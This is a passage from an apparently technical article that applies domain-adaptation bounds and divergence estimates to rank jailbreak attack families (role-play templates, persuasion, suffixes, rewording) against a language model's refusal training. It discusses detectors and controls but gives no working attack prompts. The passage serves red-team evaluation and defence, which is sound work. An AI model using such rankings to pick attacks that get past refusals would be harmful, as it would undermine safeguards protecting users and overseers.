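If an attack family raises the model's error from 2% to 60% and λ is 0.05, then ½*D* must be at least 0.53. A successful attack therefore has to make the divergence or λ large. This holds even for attacks that exploit competing objectives, which a distance based on wording may miss, because the divergence is calculated from disagreements between classifiers, including the model.

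A class that contains a large language model is so large that it probably also includes classifiers that can tell almost any attack family from the training prompts. *D* would then be close to its maximum of 2 for every family, and the ranking would be a tie. A more practical class is the set of linear classifiers on one of the model's internal representations. With this class, the theorem covers the linear classifier that best imitates the model's refusals. The model's error can exceed that classifier's by as much as the rate at which the two disagree on attack prompts, and the tester does not know that rate.

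Enlarging *H* can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for the best joint classifier, and can only raise *D*, because there are more pairs to search. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect on *D* with source and target points that are mixed together. A linear classifier cannot separate source from target but a nonlinear one does fairly well, so *D* is much larger for the nonlinear class on the same data.

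Changing the representation involves a similar trade-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that training a representation to make source and target look alike can reduce the divergence while increasing λ. Discarding information can also raise the source error. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues moved a part-of-speech tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts using three representations:

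| Representation | Estimated divergence | Training loss on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Projection learned from unlabelled text in both domains | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random projection removed most of the measured divergence, but the error more than doubled because the projection also removed information the tagger needed. A tester who tried several representations and kept the one with the smallest divergences could also end up with one that discards needed information. It is safer to fix the class and representation before computing anything, and to compare attack families only with those fixed.

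### Other losses: the discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence counts disagreements between yes-or-no decisions. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends it to other loss functions, which score the difference between two outputs. For any two classifiers in *H*, the average loss of one measured against the other may differ between the source and the target. The paper's discrepancy distance is the largest such difference over all pairs in *H*. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance equals ½*D*.

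A bound that allows real-valued losses could be useful for models whose responses are not simply refusals or compliance. Two classifiers might each output a probability of complying, and the loss would be the absolute difference between those probabilities. The bound requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The absolute difference meets both conditions, but the squared difference violates the triangle inequality.

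Let *s* be the best classifier in *H* for the source and *t* the best for the target. Mansour and colleagues prove that

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_T(*t*) + ε_S(*h*, *s*) + disc + ε_S(*s*, *t*),

where ε now stands for average loss and disc is the discrepancy distance. Neither this bound nor Ben-David and colleagues' is always the smaller, but the difference can reach a factor of three. Suppose *H* contains one classifier, with an error of 20% on both distributions. There is no pair to disagree, so the divergence is zero. Mansour and colleagues' bound gives 20%, which is exactly right. Ben-David and colleagues' gives 60%, because it counts the source error once by itself and then both errors again in λ.

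However, the change does not affect the ranking of attack families when decisions are yes-or-no. The term ε_S(*h*, *s*) involves only the source, so it is the same for every family. The discrepancy distance is half the old divergence, and both remaining terms depend on the unknown *t*. To change the ranking, a bound would have to use a different divergence rather than a rescaled one.

### Fixing the model

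Step 3 of the proof needs only the pair *h* and *b*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore hold *h* fixed and search only for its rival. Their disparity discrepancy is the largest value, over classifiers *h*′ in *H*, of

ε_T(*h*, *h*′) − ε_S(*h*, *h*′).

The one-sided version of *D* has no absolute value, so a pair of classifiers that disagrees less on the attack prompts than on the training prompts no longer counts. This version is never larger than ½*D*, and the rest of the proof still holds without changes.

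The margin disparity discrepancy adapts the disparity discrepancy to classifiers that give each option a score. A classifier's margin for an option is half the difference between that option's score and the highest competing score. The loss is 0 if the margin for the correct option is at least a chosen number ρ, 1 if the margin is zero or negative, and falls linearly in between. If a model scores refusal at 1.2 and compliance at 0.4, its margin for refusing is 0.4, so with ρ = 1 a correct refusal still has a loss of 0.6. The divergence applies the same loss to the rival's margin for the model's decision. A larger ρ shrinks the sample-size terms but makes low losses harder to achieve. The bound still includes λ, now defined as the lowest combined margin loss.

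Stavropoulos gives a form of the fixed-classifier bound in which *h* can be any classifier, including a randomised one. This suits language models, and it means that *h* no longer has to belong to the class that supplies the rivals. Stavropoulos also proposes a sharper quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error, which is the largest value over *f* in the class of

ε_T(*h*, *f*) − ε_S(*f*).

The target error of *h* is at most ε_T(*h*, *b*) + ε_T(*b*), and ε_T(*h*, *b*) is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus ε_S(*b*). The target error is therefore at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ, with no separate term for the source error of *h*. By the triangle inequality, this bound is never larger than the one from the disparity discrepancy.

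Fixing the model has a serious drawback when the goal is to predict jailbreaks, because the tester then needs the model's decisions on the attack prompts. In ordinary domain adaptation those decisions are easy to get, since anyone can run a spam filter on a new user's mail, and only the correct labels are missing. With jailbreaks, the tester already has the labels from the base requests and is trying to predict the model's decisions. A tester who had those decisions could count the errors directly instead of bounding them.

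The tester can get around this by training a stand-in classifier on source prompts to predict refusals from the model's internal representation, and using it as *h*. The bound then applies to the stand-in and doesn't account for any difference between the stand-in and the model on attack prompts. The disagreement discrepancy, which also fixes one classifier, has the same requirement. *ODD* (2025) gives a general version of the disagreement discrepancy bound that also contains λ.

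### Shrinking the class

Many classifiers in *H* would do very badly even on ordinary prompts, and a pair of these can determine the value of *D*. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) keeps only the classifiers whose source error is at most *r* and measures the largest increase in disagreement from source to target between any two of them. For refusal, this removes policies that already fail on plain harmful requests. The bound has its usual form and holds if *r* is greater than λ. This condition guarantees that *b* is kept, since ε_S(*b*) is at most λ.

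They illustrate the benefit with classifiers that cut a line at a single point. Suppose the correct label changes at 0.5, the source points are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and the target points evenly between 0 and 1. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.9, and fixing the ideal classifier reduces this only to 0.45. The localized discrepancy is zero for any *r* below 0.25, because a classifier that does well on the source must cut very close to 0.5 and so also does well on the target.

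Swapping the source and target leaves the HΔH-divergence unchanged but raises the localized discrepancy to 0.36 at *r* = 0.02. A model trained to refuse may show a similar asymmetry, since training on borderline requests should prepare it for obvious ones better than training on obvious requests prepares it for borderline ones. The HΔH-divergence cannot reflect this difference because it has the same value in both directions.

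Choosing *r* is difficult because λ is unknown. If *r* is too small, *b* may fall outside the reduced class, and the lowest joint error within that class can rise as the discrepancy falls. Zhang, Long and colleagues consider a larger *r* safer, although it increases the discrepancy. In a ranking of several families, *r* has to exceed the largest λ among them. Otherwise the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the families with the highest λ, which may include the most dangerous ones.

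### Averaging over classifiers

PAC-Bayesian theory studies a classifier that makes each decision using a member of *H* drawn at random from a distribution ρ (not the margin ρ). For refusal, the members could be copies of a model trained with different random seeds, or several classifiers that imitate its refusals. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain et al., 2017) compares how often two randomly drawn members disagree on the source and on the target. The absolute difference between these two rates is the domain disagreement, dis. It is at most ½*D*, because an average gap cannot exceed the largest one, and computing it requires no search for a worst pair.

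The bound comes from a simple identity. When two classifiers make a yes-or-no decision and disagree, exactly one is wrong. The average error is therefore half the disagreement rate plus the rate *e* at which both are wrong. Applying this to the source and the target and subtracting gives

target error ≤ source error + ½dis + |*e*_T − *e*_S|.

The last term plays the role of λ. Germain and colleagues cannot estimate it without target labels, so they assume it is low and neglect it. That assumption is dangerous for jailbreaks. If every member of the group refuses the training prompts and complies with an attack, they never disagree on either, so the domain disagreement is zero. The target error is 100%, and the neglected term accounts for all of it. Domain disagreement can detect attacks that work on only some copies of a model, but it misses those that work on all of them.

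Germain and colleagues also prove a bound that multiplies a power of *e*_S, the rate at which both classifiers are wrong on the source, by a measure of how much more likely labelled prompts are under the target than under the source. The bound needs an extra term for target prompts that could never occur in the source. Every prompt built from an unseen template falls under that term, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the tester first moves to a representation in which the two distributions overlap.

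The table compares the main options. "Labelled source prompts" are needed for the source error in every case.

| Bound | Classifiers searched | Data needed besides labelled source prompts | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence (Ben-David and colleagues) | All pairs in *H* | Unlabelled prompts from source and target | λ |
| Discrepancy distance (Mansour and colleagues) | All pairs in *H*, with a chosen loss | The same | Lowest target loss in *H*; disagreement between the best source and best target classifiers |
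| Margin disparity discrepancy (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | One rival for a fixed model | The same, plus the model's scores on the source and decisions on the target | λ, as a margin loss |
| Localized discrepancy (Zhang, Long and colleagues) | Pairs with source error of at most *r* | Unlabelled prompts from the target | λ, and so whether *r* is large enough |
| Domain disagreement (Germain and colleagues) | None; an average over random pairs | Unlabelled prompts from both, and a distribution over classifiers | Difference in the rates at which both classifiers are wrong |
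| Shift multiaccuracy (Stavropoulos) | One rival for a fixed model | The model's decisions on the target | λ |

Most of the bounds listed in Redko and colleagues' survey also contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

### What decides the ranking

Suppose a tester applies Ben-David and colleagues' theorem to one model and several attack families, with the same source sample, class, δ and number of prompts for each. The source error does not depend on the family. Neither does the square-root term. Write *C* for the sum of the two. The bound for family *k* is then

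bound_*k* = *C* + ½*D̂*_*k* + λ_*k*,

and the difference between the bounds for families A and B is

½(*D̂*_A − *D̂*_B) + (λ_A − λ_B).

With equal sample sizes, the order of the jailbreak families depends only on half the divergence plus λ. Unlabelled prompts give no information about λ, so a ranking computed from them is a ranking by divergence. Making all the bounds hold at once requires a smaller δ, but that raises every bound equally. If sample sizes differed, a family with fewer prompts would have a larger square-root term and look more dangerous for that reason alone.

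The model's own behaviour also does not affect the ranking directly, because its source error is part of *C* and, as Germain and colleagues note, the HΔH-divergence does not depend on which classifier's error is being bounded. The model can affect the ranking only through its training data or through a hypothesis class built on its internal representation.

If family A has the larger divergence, the ranking by divergence agrees with the ranking by the full bound unless

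λ_B − λ_A > ½(*D̂*_A − *D̂*_B).

For example, suppose an internal score runs from 0 for prompts that look harmless to 1 for prompts that look harmful, and *H* contains every rule that refuses prompts scoring above some cut-off. The training prompts' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the harmful prompts are exactly those scoring above 0.5. The model refuses above 0.5, so its source error is zero. Two rules disagree on exactly the prompts that score between their cut-offs, so ½*D* is the largest difference, over all intervals, between the share of source prompts and the share of target prompts that fall in the interval.

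Family A compresses the scores evenly into the range from 0.1 to 0.9 but leaves every prompt on the correct side of 0.5. That range contains all of the target prompts and 80% of the source prompts, so ½*D* is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies every prompt in both distributions correctly, so λ is zero.

Family B spreads the scores evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, so ½*D* is only 0.1. But it also moves 30% of the harmful requests below 0.5 and 30% of the harmless ones above it, scattered evenly. The best cut-off is still 0.5, and it is now wrong on 30% of the target prompts, so λ is 0.3.

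| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the divergence | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| λ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Full bound | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual error | 0 | 0.3 |

Ranking by divergence puts A first, but A never breaks the model, while B gets it to comply with 30% of harmful requests. The full bound ranks them correctly here, but even with λ known, it could rank them wrongly in other cases. If family A squeezed the scores into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, its ½*D* would be 0.5 and its bound would exceed B's, even though A would still never succeed.

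Ranking by divergence works best when λ is small or roughly equal across families. In the product-review experiments of Ben-David and colleagues, where λ was small, training on more distant types of product led to higher error. They add that they did not intend their computed values as estimates of the true error. λ seems less likely to be similar across attack families. A plain template may leave harmful requests easy to tell from harmless ones, while an encoding that the model can barely read may hide the difference almost completely. If half the requests are harmless and no classifier in *H* can tell them from the harmful ones, λ is at least 0.5. The full bound would then put that encoding near the top of the ranking, even though a model that cannot read a request cannot give much harmful help with it.

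### Estimating λ from known labels

Unlike the new user of a spam filter, jailbreak testers have target labels without running any attacks, because attack prompts inherit labels from the base requests. They can train one classifier from *H* on labelled prompts from both distributions and measure its error on held-out prompts from each. No classifier in *H* has a combined error below λ, so the sum of the two errors is an upper estimate of λ, apart from sampling error. Adding this estimate to ½*D̂* gives a ranking that accounts for both terms.

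Estimating λ requires harmless requests in the same wrappings as the harmful ones. If the source and target samples contain only harmful requests, a classifier that always refuses makes no errors, so λ is zero for every attack family and the bound ranks the families by divergence alone. Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the estimate. The estimate is too high by the difference in error between the trained classifier and the best one in *H*, and this difference may be larger for some attack families than for others.

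## Estimating the divergence between training and attack prompts

Nobody can compute the HΔH-divergence exactly for a class as large as the linear classifiers on a model's internal representation, because that would mean searching every pair of them. Testers usually take a simpler approach, training one classifier to tell source prompts from attack prompts and converting its error into a distance. The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no errors.

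### From error to distance

Such a classifier approximates the H-divergence, a simpler relative of the HΔH-divergence. Ben-David and colleagues define it as

d_H = 2 × the largest value of |P_S(*h* = 1) − P_T(*h* = 1)| over all *h* in *H*,

where P_S(*h* = 1) is the share of source prompts to which *h* gives the answer 1, and P_T(*h* = 1) is the same for the target. The HΔH-divergence looks at how often two classifiers disagree, while the H-divergence looks at how often one classifier gives a particular answer.

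Let the answer 1 mean "this prompt comes from the attack family". Suppose *h* gives that answer for a share *s* of the source prompts and a share *t* of the attack prompts. Its error rate is *s* on the source and 1 − *t* on the attacks, so its average error is *e* = (*s* + 1 − *t*)/2. Rearranging gives *t* − *s* = 1 − 2*e*, and doubling this gap gives

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2*e*).

This equals the H-divergence if *h* is the best domain classifier in *H*, but in practice *h* is whatever classifier the training produced. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train either a linear support vector machine (a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups) or a small neural network on part of the pooled examples, and measure *e* on the rest.

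The error *e* has to be the average of the classifier's error rates on source and attack prompts. When the two samples differ in size, this average can differ from the share of all prompts misclassified. With 10,000 source prompts and 100 attack prompts, a classifier that always answers "source" is wrong on only 1% of prompts, and using 1% as *e* would give a distance of 1.96. Its two error rates are 0% and 100%, so *e* is 50% and the distance is zero. Samples of equal size avoid the problem.

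### Drawing the two samples

The tester draws source prompts from the safety data and builds attack prompts by applying the family's method to a fixed list of requests. Both samples need the same proportion of harmful requests. Suppose half of the source prompts are harmless and all of the attack prompts are harmful. A classifier that recognises harm perfectly and answers "attack" for every harmful prompt is wrong on half of the source prompts and none of the attack prompts, so *e* is 25% and the distance is 1.0, even if the attack prompts contain no jailbreak.

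Duplicate prompts can raise or lower the estimated distance. If a prompt appears in both the training part and the held-out part, the classifier can memorise it, which makes the distance too large. If a prompt appears in both the source and the target, no classifier can label both copies correctly, which makes the distance smaller. The overlap test from *Tulu 3* finds attack prompts that are already in the safety data, but it is unsuitable within a template family. Any two prompts built from a long template share most of their eight-token sequences, so the test would discard nearly the whole family. Within a family, the tester should instead remove duplicates from the list of underlying requests.

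The choice of source prompts can matter a great deal. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's hidden states (the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer) with those of 1,600 reference prompts. When the researchers redrew only the reference prompts, the share of one suffix-based jailbreak family that MTK flagged on Mistral-7B ranged from 0% to 100%. They also found three formatting artifacts in one of the pools that supplied the harmful reference prompts. Across 50 runs on Llama-2, MTK separated that family from harmless prompts better when the reference set contained more of these artifacts, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A domain classifier would also use such artifacts, so it is worth checking the source sample for stray markup and repeating the estimate on several draws.

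### Choosing a representation

A classifier takes each prompt as a list of numbers, and the simplest such list is a count of its words. Ben-David and colleagues described each product review by its counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. Counts take little compute, and the tester can see which words separate the samples. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures over 130 pairings of source and target in part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis, and found that measures based on word distributions were still strong baselines for predicting a drop in performance. Those tasks used ordinary text, so the results don't show whether any distance tracks the success of attacks.

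Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers produced by a separate model, which is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Two paraphrases can therefore be close even if they share few words. But the result depends on which kinds of text the embedding model can process. If a request is written in a text encoding that the target model decodes easily, its embedding may still not capture its meaning.

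Of these representations, only hidden states depend on the model under test. Word counts (or token counts, with one fixed tokenizer) and sentence embeddings rank jailbreaks the same way for every model, and the 2023 results for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 showed that no single ranking is right for both. But computing hidden states requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them for closed models.

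A prompt has one hidden state per token and layer, so the tester must choose a token position. The last token is the usual choice because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. *SALLIE* (2026) reports that the last token worked better than an average over all tokens in three of four settings for detecting malicious inputs. But "the last token" is ambiguous, because chat models add markers after the user's message. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear classifiers to detect malicious prompts and tested each one on a dataset it had not seen. On Llama-3.1-8B, moving from the last token of the message to the last of the added markers raised detection of one set of harmful requests from 43% to 65% but cut detection of a set of malicious emails from 71% to 29%.

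It is also unclear which layer to use when measuring the divergence. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced the MTK detector, describes jailbreak prompts that start among harmful requests in the early layers and drift towards harmless ones in the later layers, and reports that the most informative layers vary from model to model. A jailbreak family may therefore look close to the harmful training prompts at one layer and far from them at another.

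Choosing the layer with the best score biases the estimate. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) selects a layer for its jailbreak detector by cross-validated accuracy, and acknowledges that the resulting accuracy is not a fully nested estimate, since the same data were used to choose the layer and to score it. Picking the best layer separately for each attack family would raise every distance by a different amount. Fixing one layer for all families in advance avoids this. Reporting the distance at every layer also works, as long as nobody singles out one layer after seeing the attack results.

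### Hidden states and surface patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give evidence that hidden states may reflect how a prompt looks as well as what it means. They trained linear classifiers on hidden states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and these were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too.

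Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The hidden-state classifiers were right about only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts and labeled the rest malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned sentence patterns that were common in the harmful datasets. The language models themselves were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether requests were safe, so they could distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones even though the linear classifiers had not learned to.

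A domain classifier is even more likely to rely on such patterns, because differences in phrasing can distinguish source prompts from attack prompts. If word counts already separate the two samples, a large distance in hidden states adds little information.

Safety training may have little effect on these distances. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on base models, which have had no safety training. Accuracy on an unseen dataset was 33% for the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 34% for the trained version. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 47% and 42%. Much of what a linear classifier finds in hidden states therefore probably comes from pretraining. The distances could still be useful, since Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs changed which jailbreaks worked far more than separate rounds of safety training did. A tester can check the effect of safety training by computing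 each distance in the base model as well. If the two sets of distances agree, they reflect how the model represents the prompts more than how it learned to refuse them.

### Fitting the classifier and testing it

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the basic procedure. An evaluator labels the source prompts 0 and the attack prompts 1, shuffles them together, and splits them into two parts. The evaluator then trains a classifier on one part and compares its accuracy on the other with what chance alone would produce.

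Testing on held-out prompts is essential. Each hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so linear classifiers on them have a VC dimension of 4,097. With fewer prompts than that, some linear classifier can almost always separate the two samples perfectly, even if both came from the same distribution. Its training error would be zero, so the estimated distance would be 2. Any scaling or compression of the hidden states should also be fitted on the training prompts alone, or information about the held-out prompts leaks into the classifier.

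A single split into training and held-out prompts wastes data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that a test of this kind cannot use the full sample, which makes it unsuitable for small datasets, and that it can miss real differences because accuracy changes in discrete steps. Some published attack families are very small. For example, three persuasion families in the collection that Tehabsim and colleagues used have 19, 37 and 44 prompts. Cross-validation helps by dividing the prompts into, say, five parts and holding out each part in turn while the classifier trains on the other four. All versions of a request should stay in the same part, so that the classifier cannot score well by recognising requests it has already seen.

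Since the distance equals 2 − 4*e*, its standard error is four times that of *e*. With *n* held-out predictions, half from each sample, that is roughly

4 × √[*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*].

For an error of 10%, the 95% interval is about ±0.07 with 1,000 predictions and ±0.24 with 100. This formula treats the predictions as independent, which is wrong if several prompts share a request. A bootstrap can account for this dependence. The tester repeatedly draws requests at random with replacement, takes the held-out predictions for every prompt built from them, and recomputes the distance. Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap draws for their detection rates, though they warn that such intervals give no information about attack families outside the sample.

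The tester then builds a permutation baseline by pooling the two samples, reassigning the labels "source" and "attack" at random, and repeating the entire procedure, including any choice of layer. Doing this many times shows what distances to expect when both samples come from the same distribution. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes that the method works for any statistic that compares two samples.

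Beating this baseline shows only that the samples differ, which is already fairly clear for a jailbreak. A stricter baseline is the distance between two parts of the safety data, such as the prompts from WildJailbreak and those from WildGuardMix. This distance can also be surprisingly large. Fomin trained a classifier on a benchmark of 18 datasets to identify which one a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the final layer's hidden states and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many separate signals. So two ordinary collections of prompts may be far apart merely because different people compiled them.

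### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without training a classifier. It uses a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), which is a score for how similar two represented prompts are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from the source, *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from the target, and E is an average. To estimate it, the tester averages the similarity over all pairs of different source prompts, all pairs of different attack prompts, and all mixed pairs. If these averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.30. For two samples from the same distribution the estimate is close to zero and can be slightly negative.

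The most common kernel is the Gaussian,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The bandwidth σ sets how close two prompts must be to count as similar. If σ is tiny, no prompt resembles any other. If it is huge, all prompts look the same. MMD is near zero in both cases.

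The usual choice is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) tested a range of bandwidths around the median in simulations and describes the median as a reasonable choice. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) calls it more principled to pick the bandwidth that maximises the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

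Both recommendations are about detecting a difference, while a ranking compares the sizes of several differences. If the tester recomputes the median for every attack family, the families are measured on different scales. A family far from the source raises the median, which widens σ and makes its prompts look more like the source. It is better to use one bandwidth for all families, such as the median distance among source prompts, and then check whether the ranking changes at half or double that value, which would mean it depends on an arbitrary setting.

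### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in the two samples. Let *p*(*w*) be the share of all source words that are the word *w*, let *q*(*w*) be the same for the attack prompts, and let *m*(*w*) be the average of the two. Then

JS = ½ Σ *p*(*w*) log₂[*p*(*w*)/*m*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *q*(*w*) log₂[*q*(*w*)/*m*(*w*)],

where each sum runs over all words and a word with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the samples have no words in common.

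This measure needs no classifier or kernel, but it is crude. Every text encoding that leaves no ordinary words gets a score of 1, whether or not the model can decode it. For long templates, the score mostly reflects the template, since a 200-word template around a 15-word request supplies 93% of the words. The measure also ignores word order, so scrambling the words within each prompt would not change the score.

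Small samples inflate the estimate because many rare words appear in only one sample by chance, so even two halves of the same dataset can have an estimated divergence well above zero. The permutation baseline shows how much of a score comes from this effect. Using the same number of words for every family keeps the effect similar across the ranking.

### Which measures enter a bound

The HΔH-divergence and total variation distance both appear in bounds that cover yes-or-no classifiers. The survey by Redko and colleagues also lists a bound with MMD, but it is for regression, where the output is a number, and it too contains a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. MMD is the largest gap between the source and target averages of any function in a set of smooth functions determined by the kernel. A bound can use that gap if the disagreement between two predictors belongs to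 the set. Refusal decisions jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-off, but the Gaussian kernel's set contains only continuous functions. MMD is therefore a heuristic for refusals, though it might support a bound for a model's probability of complying. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not appear in the survey's list of bounds, and the version based on word counts is purely a heuristic.

The proxy A-distance is not a valid substitute for the HΔH-divergence, although it looks the most promising because it comes from the same theory and uses the same scale from 0 to 2. The theorem needs a number at least as large as the HΔH-divergence, and the proxy is too small, as Ben-David and colleagues say of their own estimate.

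First, the trained classifier may not be the best one in *H*. A worse classifier has a larger error *e*, which makes the estimated distance smaller. If the best linear classifier errs on 5% of prompts and training finds one that errs on 12%, the H-divergence is 1.80 but the proxy is 1.52. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. The size of the underestimate may also differ between families, which can change their order.

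The second is that the H-divergence is no larger than the HΔH-divergence. The class of linear classifiers includes one that always complies, and any other classifier disagrees with it exactly when that other classifier refuses. The HΔH-divergence is therefore a maximum over all the comparisons used in the H-divergence and many others.

The gap between the two can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose *H* contains two refusal rules and their opposites. One rule refuses harmful requests and the other refuses requests with alarming words. Half of the training requests are harmful, and exactly those contain alarming words, so the two rules always agree. Half of the requests in the attack family are also harmful, but the harmful ones all use mild words and the harmless ones all use alarming words, so the rules always disagree.

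Each rule refuses half of the prompts in both distributions, so no rule separates source from target, and the H-divergence is 0. The disagreement rate rises from 0% on the training prompts to 100% on the attack prompts, so the HΔH-divergence is 2. A model that follows the alarming-words rule makes no errors on the training data and is wrong about every attack prompt. The joint error λ is zero because the other rule is always right, so a bound that used the H-divergence would put this model's target error at zero. Ganin and colleagues give a version of the theorem that uses the H-divergence. As printed, it fails in this example once the samples are large enough to make its sample-size terms small.

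A neural network domain classifier would help in this example because it can learn to detect prompts that are harmful or contain alarming words, but not both. Training may not find the best network, however, so the result may still underestimate the divergence. A tester can rank families by the proxy A-distance, but the sum of source error, half the proxy and λ is not a guaranteed upper bound on a model's error.

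### Confounds and controls

A domain classifier uses whatever features separate the samples most easily, and these may have nothing to do with whether the model will refuse. In that case, the distance is still a valid estimate of the divergence, but it cannot explain why an attack works.

Building controls into the samples works better than removing unwanted information from the hidden states afterwards, which is unreliable. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset and retrained the detectors of malicious prompts. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, but rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The signals for a prompt's origin and its harmfulness partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

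**Topic.** The requests behind the attacks may concern different subjects from the safety data. The most useful control is to pair every attack prompt with the same request stripped of its jailbreak wrapping, and to treat these unwrapped requests as a separate sample. Their distance from the safety data shows how much the choice of requests contributes to the divergence. The distance between the wrapped and unwrapped requests shows what the wrapping adds, since those two samples cover the same topics.

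The harmless requests in the source and target also need to be comparable. If the source contains borderline requests and the target contains only routine ones, the classifier may detect that difference instead of the jailbreak. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that its measure, which tracks a model's uncertainty from layer to layer, separated harmful prompts from routine chat much better than from harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted the hidden states of seven attack families beside four different sets of harmless prompts. The families differed in position and spread, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots were three-dimensional projections, so they cannot establish how separable the families are in the full space.

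**Length.** Jailbreaks are often much longer than plain requests. A classifier that uses only the number of tokens will show how much this matters. If it misclassifies 10% of prompts, length alone gives a distance of 1.60. To control for length, the tester can pad the unwrapped requests with varied harmless text until they are as long as the attack prompts, then measure the padded requests' distance from the source.

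If a jailbreak repeats a template that is absent from the safety data, the classifier can identify the attack prompts perfectly from that fixed string. As a control, the tester can put the same requests into a harmless placebo, a fixed text of the same length that should not affect refusal, such as a paragraph about gardening. If the placebo prompts are as far from the safety data as the jailbreak prompts, the distance reflects the presence of a fixed string. For a family with many templates, the tester can also keep whole templates out of the classifier's training data to see whether the templates share anything beyond their exact words.

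Tehabsim and colleagues reported that the 500 prompts in SAA, a released suffix dataset, all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. The dataset therefore covers a single topic despite its size, and a domain classifier could identify all of it from that one request. As a control, they created a new set of 850 different requests, each with and without a suffix from the original data.

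With suffixes, the MTK detector flagged 11.2% of the prompts on Llama-2 and 1.8% on Vicuna, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Without suffixes, it flagged 93.5% on Llama-2 but only 6.7% on Vicuna. The suffix therefore explains most of the detector's misses on Llama-2 but few of those on Vicuna. Distance measurements need the same comparison, because an attack family's plain requests may already be far from the training prompts.

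### Three invented families

Suppose a tester compares three attack families on one model, using hidden states from one layer. For each family, the tester uses 500 held-out prompts from the source and 500 from that family. Family A puts requests into a fixed role-play template, family B adds persuasive arguments to them, and family C lightly rewords them.

| Family | Classifier error | Proxy A-distance | 95% interval |
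|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed template | 2% | 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92 | 1.89 to 1.95 |
| B: persuasion | 10% | 2(1 − 0.20) = 1.60 | 1.53 to 1.67 |
| C: light rewording | 35% | 2(1 − 0.70) = 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 |

The intervals do not overlap, so the order A, B, C is unlikely to be due to sampling error. With only 50 prompts from each side, the intervals for A and B would overlap.

The order may still depend on the type of classifier. If the tester switched from a linear classifier to a neural network, the error might fall from 10% to 9% for B and from 35% to 8% for C. Their distances would then be 1.64 and 1.68, so C would rank above B.

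The low proxy distance for C also does not limit how often the attack works, because the true HΔH-divergence can be larger. Suppose the model's source error is 0.02 and λ is 0.05. Adding half of C's proxy distance of 0.60 gives 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37, an apparent limit of 37% on the model's error on C's prompts. If red-teaming then found an error of 60%, the theorem would still hold, but the true divergence would have to be at least 1.06.

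Next, the tester runs a control for each family with the same list of requests.

| Family | Distance | Control | Distance of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | Requests in a fixed harmless text of equal length | 1.88 |
| B | 1.60 | Requests padded with varied harmless text to equal length | 0.80 |
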